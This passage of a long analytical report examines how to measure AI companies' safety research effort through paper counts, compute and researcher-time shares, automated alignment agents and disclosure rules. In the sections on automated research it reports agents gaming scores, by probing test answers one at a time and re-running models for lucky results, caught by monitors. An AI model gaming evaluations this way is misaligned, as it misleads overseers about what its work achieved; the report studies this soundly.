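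The counts are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap.

Finke discounts the comparison of DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic because DeepMind's figure comes from a research index, which includes far more than the other two companies choose to put on their blogs. He thinks DeepMind's figure is the closest of the three to a share of researcher time. OpenAI also seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke's readers added that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety.

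A more serious objection from the same discussion is that none of these companies publishes most of the research that makes its best models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that they rarely are. Suppose the 150 safety researchers at our invented laboratory write 60 papers a year and its 850 capability researchers write 340. If the laboratory publishes them all, safety's share of papers is 15%, the same as its share of researcher time. If it publishes every safety paper but only 60 of the capability papers, safety's share is 50%. A company could therefore raise safety's share of its papers by publishing less of its capability research.

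Companies also keep some safety research to themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. It suggests reasons why other work might stay private. A safety method may also make a model more useful, so a company won't want competitors to have it. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to get around it. Some researchers may not want to write a paper.

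These reasons affect some topics more than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, as Delaney and colleagues note, while some research on resisting attacks (robustness) is safer to withhold. In their count, interpretability accounts for 24% of the papers and robustness for 13%, but the split could be quite different if unpublished work were included. The largest category, at 39%, is better ways of using human feedback in training. This is close to one of the cases that are hard to classify as safety or capability research, and leaving it out would cut the total from 80 papers to 49.

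### Papers at the main conferences

Conference papers are easier to compare because they all pass the same kind of review. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences that accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A language model from DeepSeek used the papers' titles and abstracts to sort them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

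| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place. The conferences grew a little more than fourfold, and safety's share of papers grew about 25-fold.

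McAleese estimates that the number of dedicated technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at these conferences increased more than fifteenfold. Most of the new papers seem to come from people he didn't count. The team obtained the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 and searched the first page and the acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and confirmed a connection for 150 papers, or 16%, compared with 5 of the 9 papers in 2019.

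The 16% is a lower bound, because the team estimates that its search missed about a tenth of the affiliations. If we correct for that and assume all 45 missing papers had such a connection, the share rises to only about 21%. Organisations that aren't on the list could raise it further, but the result still fits McAleese's suspicion that safety work at universities has grown faster than the dedicated organisations.

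It is less clear how much of this growth is new effort, because the classifier reads only titles and abstracts, and a researcher who described a project as robustness work in 2019 might call the same project AI safety today. The team tried to avoid this with detailed instructions but admits that the boundary with neighbouring topics is fuzzy. The team also did not score papers by relevance to catastrophic risk, because it found that language models judge this poorly.

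Counts for individual organisations depend on who gets credit for joint work. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107. OpenAI's name is on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, often because their researchers advised or helped people elsewhere.

### Safety's share of all AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, covers a much larger literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

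The current edition of ETO's *Research Almanac*, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives figures by country from which we can estimate safety's share of AI articles. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO puts at 21% of the world total, so there were about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. The increase from 2% may not be real, because the country shares are rounded and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes improvements to the underlying data since the earlier edition.

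ETO counted about 56,000 safety papers between 2019 and 2024, while the three conferences had 585. The counts differ partly because the conferences accept only a small part of AI research, and partly because ETO defines safety much more broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes bias, explainability, human-computer interaction and the testing of AI systems in use. Many of these topics were already well established in 2019, which probably explains why American safety articles grew by only 66% in ETO's data while safety papers at the conferences rose from 9 to 370.

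ETO's definition also produces an unexpected ranking of companies. Safety makes up 9% of IBM's AI articles and 7% of Microsoft's, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published enough safety articles to make the top ten. The ranking may be accurate for safety as ETO defines it, but someone worried about the most advanced models would learn very little from it.

### Design work in a count of papers

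Counting papers gives a theory paper the same weight as a report on an experiment that took 45,000 chip-hours. It therefore removes the bias against research that needs little compute, as long as the research ends in a paper.

Much design work never appears in a count of publications. A company may write a safety case for internal use, or keep an evaluation secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it. A compute share at least includes the 0.1 units that a designer in our laboratory uses. Even published design work can be missed. Anthropic released Claude's constitution to the public, but a count of conference papers would leave it out, and a count of blog posts would give it the same weight as a two-page update.

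The conference data contain very little design work. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, while agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act), policy and governance, and strategy and forecasting account for 61 combined, or 2.6%. Another 55 are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. These counts may reflect where people publish more than what they work on, because a large part of safety research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts.

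ETO's rules deliberately leave out some design work. They exclude research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later research are less likely to qualify. Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the agenda about the diamond and the security camera, would probably not count.

Including blog posts would capture more theory, but it can reverse the apparent trend in output. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), an early catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, recorded a drop in technical papers from safety organisations, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. The database does not settle which trend is right, because a typical post contains less research than a typical paper and the search for posts was haphazard.

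### Giving papers different weights

Finke's study counts every publication equally, which he considers its biggest fault. He suggests weighting each one by its number of authors or by an estimate of the effort behind it. Other researchers use citations.

Authors can enter a count in two ways. Fractional counting splits a paper among its contributors, so a company with two of eight authors gets a quarter of a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adjusts for authorship and credits OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI and Anthropic with 62. This is a fairer way to divide joint work, but a small paper still has the same total weight as a large one. Finke's suggestion would instead give more weight to papers with more authors. The following example compares it with a simple count:

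| | Papers | Authors | Working years | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory paper | 1 | 3 | 3 | Almost none |
| Report on a large experiment | 1 | 10 | 5 | 45,000 |
| Unpublished safety case | 0 | 0 | 4 | Almost none |

The design work, which consisted of the theory paper and the safety case, took 7 of the 12 working years, or 58%. It gets 50% of the credit in a simple count of papers, but 23% if we weight each paper by its number of authors. Weighting by authors makes the estimate worse here because the ten experimenters spent half a year each on the project, while the three theorists spent a full year each. It also favours capability research if companies credit everyone who helped build a new model. A single report with 500 names would count as much as fifty safety papers with ten authors each.

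Weighting by citations would raise safety's share. In ETO's 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, so a share of 2% by articles becomes 3.5% by citations. But citations depend on who wrote the paper as well as what is in it. After allowing for topic, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that a company's paper had about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with at most 2% for an academic paper. Company research may be better, or more people may read it because the companies are famous, but in either case the citations don't measure how many hours went into it.

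The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* calls the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". It argues that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that work close to a popular topic such as self-driving cars can crowd out the rest. New papers have had no time to collect citations. The totals also depend on which papers are included. A critic noticed that the database included a paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind but left out another that Hendrycks had led in the same year, which had no DeepMind co-authors and four times the citations.

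Weighting papers by effort would be the best fix, but nobody knows how much effort each one took. Language models could try to estimate it, though they can't tell from a paper whether the idea took an afternoon or two years. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers that Claude built for a former trader who was new to the field. He began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Claude confidently classed as safety research. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and compute requirements. The compute score could help to separate design work from large experiments, but he advises readers not to rely much on any of the three scores.

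Researchers can report how much effort their papers took. Someone could ask the researchers behind 200 randomly chosen safety papers how many months each of them spent and how many chip-hours they used, then apply the averages to papers of the same kind. This would put published theory and published experiments on a common scale for the first time. It wouldn't help with unpublished work, for which only the company that did the work has the records.

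Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) a much better version of his study. It replaces counting with judgement. Seven outside reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Reviewers can recognise when one document matters more than ten papers, but they still depend largely on public material, and their grades cover a company's policies and conduct as well as its research. Rankings need particular care because a company can rise simply because another falls. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, the Future of Life Institute reports, so Meta would have gained one of its two places even if it had not improved.

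### Did the research solve the problem?

We could ask whether researchers solved a safety problem stated in advance, instead of counting papers. This suits a few problems well, such as Anthropic's exercise with a planted hidden objective, where nobody could dispute the score because the organisers knew the answer. But companies need to find flaws that nobody planted, and success in the exercise is only indirect evidence that the same methods would find those.

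It is harder to tell when other problems have been solved. In Eliciting Latent Knowledge, one convincing counterexample is enough to reject a training method, but a long search that finds none doesn't prove that the method works. A defence against jailbreaks may stop every known attack and then fail against one that someone invents the following month. Anyone counting solved problems must then decide whether the defence was ever a solution and whether to remove it from the count.

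Progress on one problem can also make another worse. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy. It finds no framework for making these trade-offs. The standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time don't exist either. If a new method improves privacy by ten points but reduces fairness by five, people with different priorities will disagree about whether that counts as a result.

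The deepest disagreement is over which problems matter. One of Finke's readers argued that nothing the companies do under the name of safety could prevent human extinction, in which case their output is zero however many papers they publish. The trader who built the database thinks that most of its papers are not substantive and that academics wrote many of them to advance their careers. Researchers who want to make today's models more reliable would value both the companies' work and the papers in the database far more. Better data wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what future AI systems will be like.

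An outside body could at least publish a list of problems each year, with tests and judges chosen before the work begins, so that companies couldn't pick easy problems after the fact. It would still have to report the effort alongside the results. If ten teams fail at a hard problem for a year while one team solves an easy problem in a month, a count of results would include only the easy problem. If a funder paid only for results, soon nobody would be willing to try the hard one.

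## When AI agents do the research

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with little human help. If an agent takes over a task, the hours a researcher used to spend on it no longer appear in the staff records. The task instead uses internal inference, the compute a company uses to run models for its own work. A measure of compute then includes some of the thinking as well as the experiments, and the researcher's remaining hours go mostly into deciding what the agent should do and checking what it did.

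Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, they supplied 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. A researcher in our invented laboratory costs $500,000 a year, so agents used at the 90th-percentile rate would cost more than three times as much as the researcher using them.

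Agents can also change safety's share of compute. Suppose each of the laboratory's 1,000 researchers used $1.75 million worth of agents a year. That would add 1,750 units of compute, and 15% of it would go to safety because 15% of the researchers work on safety. Safety's share of compute would rise from 3.4% to 6.7%, even if nobody changed projects. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since safety got 6% of its research compute in the July week but 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. There could be other explanations, such as safety teams taking up agents sooner than other teams.

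Agent hours are harder to interpret than researcher hours. An agent may write in minutes what would take a person a day, or spend an hour waiting for a training run to finish. There is also no agreed way to count agent hours. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If they ran around the clock, they would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour days every day, or about 17 for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Anthropic may use agents much more heavily than OpenAI does, or the two companies may count different things.

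### Weak models supervising strong ones

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 lets us compare the measures on a single project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open safety problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

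gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result),

where the best possible result is what the strong student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents started with the code for these methods. They proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum, and after five days and a total of 800 agent-hours they had recovered 97%. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

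The table compares the two attempts, assuming eight-hour days, pay of $150 an hour (the rate paid to human researchers in a later Anthropic study) and chips at $2 an hour.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gap recovered | 23% | 97% |
| Human time | 112 hours | Setting up and checking only |
| Agent hours | 0 | 800 |
| Compute | Training small models | At most about 9,000 chip-hours |
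| Cost | $16,800 in pay, plus compute | $18,000 |

If a company replaced the researchers with the agents, its safety effort would fall almost to zero measured in human time, rise from zero measured in agent hours, and stay about the same measured in dollars. Compute would rise, but 9,000 chip-hours is only a fifth of our estimate for Gemma Scope, so the company's compute share would barely change.

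The table leaves out the considerable human effort that went into building the test. People chose the problem and the scoring, and removed patterns from the data that would have let the agents cheat. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. A few sentences of human guidance therefore made a large difference to the result while adding almost no hours.

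The 97% also overstates what the agents achieved. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also gamed the scoring by changing their answer to one test question at a time and working out the correct answer from whether the score rose. The hours they spent doing this still count as research hours.

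### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to problems closer to everyday safety training. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and gave each one to five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator.

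Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the models' original scores and perfect scores. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not seen.

The ten main runs took at most 2,400 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that inference cost roughly $4 per agent-hour, or at most about $9,600 in total. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, including those in side experiments. Training a model for half an hour with each method would take about 800 chip-hours, or $1,600 at our assumed price. Inference therefore seems to have cost several times as much as the training runs, so a compute figure for this project would mostly measure the agents' labour. These estimates leave out the compute for testing the models and monitoring the agents.

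For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. At $150 an hour, their time could have cost as much as $33,600. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of those methods will have scored well by luck, so the best one's score overstates how well it works. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents, and they add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

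The methods may also have made the models less useful. The study rejected a method only if it clearly damaged general ability, and the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

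The larger limitation is that the agents needed a benchmark for every failure, so the study did not cover failures too new or too rare to have one. People chose the benchmarks and checked each candidate by reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

### How much of its research Claude leads

For the April and August experiments, people chose problems because they suited agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of a task under close direction,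 and none was at AL5.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

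IT之家 does not report how Anthropic weighted the tasks, and the weights could change the result a lot. If Claude led 26 of 100 kinds of task, but those 26 had taken up only a tenth of researchers' time, the index would be 26% with equal weights and 10% with weights based on that time. If the weights were the hours people spend now, a task would lose weight as Claude took it over. The best weights for measuring effort would probably be the hours each task would take people without AI, although someone would have to estimate them.

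The 26% covers safety and capability research together. It might be the same whether Claude leads half of the safety work and a quarter of the rest, or almost none of the safety work. The 12% safety share of AI-driven research compute can't distinguish these cases, because it measures where the compute goes, not how much of each kind of work AI does. A separate index for safety would be more useful here than a more precise combined index.

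Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to Business Today, acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Still, work records are a better basis for the index than opinions. METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Outside reviewers could improve the index by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

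### Where design work goes

OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It did not publish a measurement of that share, but its other figures fit that expectation. Researchers used agents more for every kind of research task between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. People still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

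Anthropic similarly says in *When AI builds itself* that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still take compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing the code has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time.

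Suppose a project takes 100 hours of researcher time, 80 for coding and experiments and 20 for choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents take over the coding and experiments, design work goes from a fifth of the human time to all of it, though it still takes 20 hours. One researcher could then direct five such projects in the time one used to take. A company that reported only researcher time would show the same effort for five times as many projects.

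If agents do the design work, it is counted as compute, but the amount may look very small. Suppose our laboratory replaced its 100 safety designers with agents, hour for hour, at $22 an hour. Their 170,000 hours a year would cost about $3.7 million, or 3.7 units of compute. That is less than the 10 units the designers used themselves, so safety's share of compute would fall from 3.4% to 3.3%. Its share of researcher time would fall from 15% to 5.6%. Safety effort would therefore appear lower on both measures, even if the agents did the work just as well. If the laboratory instead spent the designers' entire $50 million in wages on agents, it would get more than 2 million agent-hours, and safety's share of compute would rise to 4.3%.

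Design work that people still do themselves remains hard to measure by compute. In both of Anthropic's experiments, that work included deciding what counts as success. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Agents could spend thousands of hours testing ideas against one such evaluation.

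Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with a human researcher's idea and 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two sets produced similar results. People may therefore no longer need to suggest a method to agents when a failure is well defined, but they still need to define the failure.

### Is safety research harder to automate?

If agents speed up capability research before safety research, companies could build more dangerous systems faster than they learn to control them. The main reason to expect capability research to speed up first is that many safety results are harder to check. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same capability task, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. Anyone can confirm that by timing the code and testing that it still works.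 Nobody has a comparable test of whether a safety case has overlooked a way for a model to cause harm.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of what the paper calls fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise, and people may miss errors in the results. Even correct results could lead to an overconfident conclusion if someone combines them badly.

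People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect the problem to be worse with agents. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers' experience is less help in finding them. Agents' solutions may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate. And agents that share the same weights and training data may make the same mistake, so agreement among ten of them could be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one.

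Reviewers can try to judge the work itself or the system that produced it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. AI systems can help people judge the work, but Carlsmith suspects that this help has limits. He finds it hard to see how it would let average workers from an online job site assess new research in string theory. To judge the system, people can study how it behaves and look inside it for signs of deception, which requires methods that safety researchers are still developing.

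Safety research may also get slower feedback. The August agents could try a new idea after half an hour of training, but Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and then only rarely. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

However, safety research includes many problems that agents can already score, as the August study shows, and progress on those would free researchers for the rest. Checking a method can also be much quicker than inventing one. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, though they expect checking to become harder.

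Checking results is also a problem in capability research. If a model can do most week-long tasks, testing an improved version on harder ones may take more than a week, and the large runs that show whether an idea scales are expensive. Safety research probably needs less compute per researcher. If so, a sudden supply of cheap agent labour could help safety research more than capability research, which would run short of chips sooner.

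Agents could also help with checking. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a way for weak models to supervise strong ones across many subjects, people could use it to train agents for fuzzier tasks. But Anthropic would first have to know that the method works on those tasks, where it has no correct answers to compare with. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution, although Anthropic tried only one method and used a simple way of scoring it.

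The evidence so far supports automating the parts of safety research that have reliable tests, but there is little evidence about automating work on threat models, theory or safety cases. We could learn more by planting known errors in agent-written capability and safety reports and counting how many the reviewers find. If they caught 90% of the errors in capability reports and 40% in safety reports, we would know that checking is less reliable for safety work, and roughly by how much.

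If safety research turns out to be harder to automate than capability research, the share of researcher time could mislead in a new way. Suppose agents take over half the hours of our laboratory's capability research and none of its safety research, and the laboratory cuts its capability staff from 850 to 425. Safety's share of researcher time rises from 15% to 26%, although the laboratory is doing no more safety research than before and can now expand its capability research by adding agents.

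## Reporting several indicators together

In that example, safety's share of compute would fall. The agents that replace half of the capability researchers run on chips, so capability research would use more compute while safety research used the same amount as before. Readers who saw only the rise in safety's share of researcher time might praise the laboratory, but if they saw both figures they would ask what had happened to the capability researchers.

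### Fourteen metrics of automation

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that companies track fourteen metrics together. They designed the set to track automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight, not to measure safety effort, but about half of the metrics are relevant to both purposes. The others include how often AI systems try to sabotage research and which actions they may take without human approval.

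For each metric, Chan and colleagues rate how feasible it would be to collect and how sensitive the information is:

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Activity on researchers' screens, which software sorts into categories | Moderate | Low to moderate | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Also changes with funding, the job market and strategy |
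| Distribution of compute | Operations used for training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external inference | Moderate to high | High | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a fraction of research spending | High | Moderate | Rises with larger training runs or dearer chips, not just automation |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their tasks | High | Low | Estimates are subjective |
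| Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores on safety tasks and capability tasks | High | Low | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Trials of people and AI | Results for people alone, AI alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the tasks and the people recruited |

The ratings are judgements of the metrics as tools for tracking automation. Measuring safety effort also requires separating safety research from capability research, which most of the metrics don't do.

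The time tracker, for example, would sort researchers' work into eleven categories. One covers designing experiments and forming hypotheses, which hardly appear in a company's compute records. But that category would include both inventing a test for dangerous capabilities and planning a faster way to train models. The compute categories don't separate safety work from capabilities work either, since experiments and internal inference can serve either purpose. Headcount comes closest to separating them, because Chan and colleagues want it broken down by team.

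A company could fill the gap by attaching a project label to both its researchers' hours and its computing jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest that one AI classifier could tag the jobs on a company's chips and another could tag the logs of its agents. The same classifiers could tag each job as safety or capability research, but they would have to be very accurate. Suppose safety gets 5% of research compute and the classifier labels 95% of each kind of work correctly. It correctly labels 4.75 of the 5 percentage points of safety research, but it also labels 4.75 points of capability research as safety. The company would report a safety share of 9.5%, nearly double the true figure.

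The surveys could also measure how much AI speeds up research, which hours and chip counts leave out. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this speedup between safety teams and the teams that train new models. In our invented laboratory, safety gets 15% of researcher time. If AI tripled each capability researcher's output but raised each safety researcher's by only 50%, safety would supply about 8% of the laboratory's research output, even though its share of researcher time hadn't changed.

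Staff estimates can be far too high. In October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up in the company's overall progress at only about twofold. It also reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Research also needs compute, and in a July note METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for overall research to go twice as fast.

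A comparison between teams could still be useful if everyone exaggerates equally. If safety and capability researchers both overstate their gains by a factor of four, the ratio of their gains is still correct. The ratio would be wrong if capability researchers exaggerated more because they were more enthusiastic about AI.

Tests could give an earlier warning than surveys. Most of the other metrics measure automation that has already happened, but a test can show that AI systems are improving faster at capability tasks than at safety tasks before companies reorganise their work around those systems. Existing tests mainly cover software engineering. Chan and colleagues call for more tests with tasks that resemble safety research, such as interpreting a model's internal workings or attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

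### Who should see the figures

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report from August 2026, recommends that companies voluntarily publish how they divide their compute among activities and how their research staff and use of AI for research are changing. The institute opposes a legal mandate for these figures and would require companies to disclose publicly only how they manage risk.

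The Institute for Progress's proposed compute breakdown covers several kinds of training, other research and serving customers, but has no category for safety. The institute also wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines for managing very rapid AI progress, including how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The figures it wants companies to publish wouldn't show whether anyone was following that part of the guidelines.

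*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. It defines AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, which excludes research aimed only at safety. Its list of indicators includes the distribution of research spending and patterns of research employment, but it singles out neither as especially valuable or easy to collect. That makes sense for tracking automation, since a company may give its researchers less and less to do for some time before laying any off. Someone measuring safety effort would probably rank both much higher.

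These proposals differ on how public the figures should be. The Institute for Progress generally favours public disclosure and considers the commercial risks manageable. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of compute distribution and capital share, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Workshop participants disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what to share and discourage the informal exchanges that officials already find useful. They describe a two-tier system as one option, with detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public.

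Industry totals would be a poor way to report safety effort. If one company used 12% of its research compute for safety and three others of the same size used 2% each, the industry figure would be 4.5%, and nobody outside the companies could tell which one had used 12%.

The case for secrecy is also weaker for a safety share than for a full account of how a company does its research, because a competitor can't learn much about training a better model from the share. Anthropic gave METR access to a range of internal data but kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But less than two months earlier, Anthropic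 had published the share of its research compute that went to safety, which was 6%.

Outsiders could trust such a figure more if someone independent had checked it. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. An evaluator with that access could compare the labels on a sample of jobs with what the researchers were doing.

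### What the law requires

No US or EU law in force appears to require AI companies to disclose how much researcher time, compute or money they give to safety research. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some models to disclose training compute, as Chan and colleagues note, but that figure doesn't show what share of a company's compute went to safety.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework. A company could describe its procedures in full without revealing how many people carry them out. Toner and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reveal little about how much of their research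 companies have automated. Both also seem to reveal little about safety effort.

In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry for national defence, to collect information privately from frontier AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would learn from these reports about dangers a company had found, but not how many people were working on them.

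Companies could add measures of safety effort to reports they already have to write. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments* proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use internally. The proposal could inform both public documents and the private periodic reports that developers submit under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The shares of researcher time and compute that go to safety would fit beside the mitigations, although the public would not see them in a private report.

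### Two shares in four combinations

The time share and the compute share are most useful together when they cover the same company and period and follow the same rule for what counts as safety research. Each can rise or fall, which gives four patterns:

| Time share | Compute share | Likely explanations | What would decide between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Safety research grew, or the company relabelled other work as safety | Both shares recalculated under the old rule |
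| Rises | Falls | Design work grew, safety experimenters ran short of chips, or agents replaced capability researchers | Safety teams' refused requests for compute, and the number of capability researchers |
| Falls | Rises | Agents took over safety researchers' work, or designers left and experiments grew | The split of safety compute between internal inference and experiments |
| Falls | Falls | The company cut safety research, or capability research grew faster | The researcher-years and chip-hours that went to safety |

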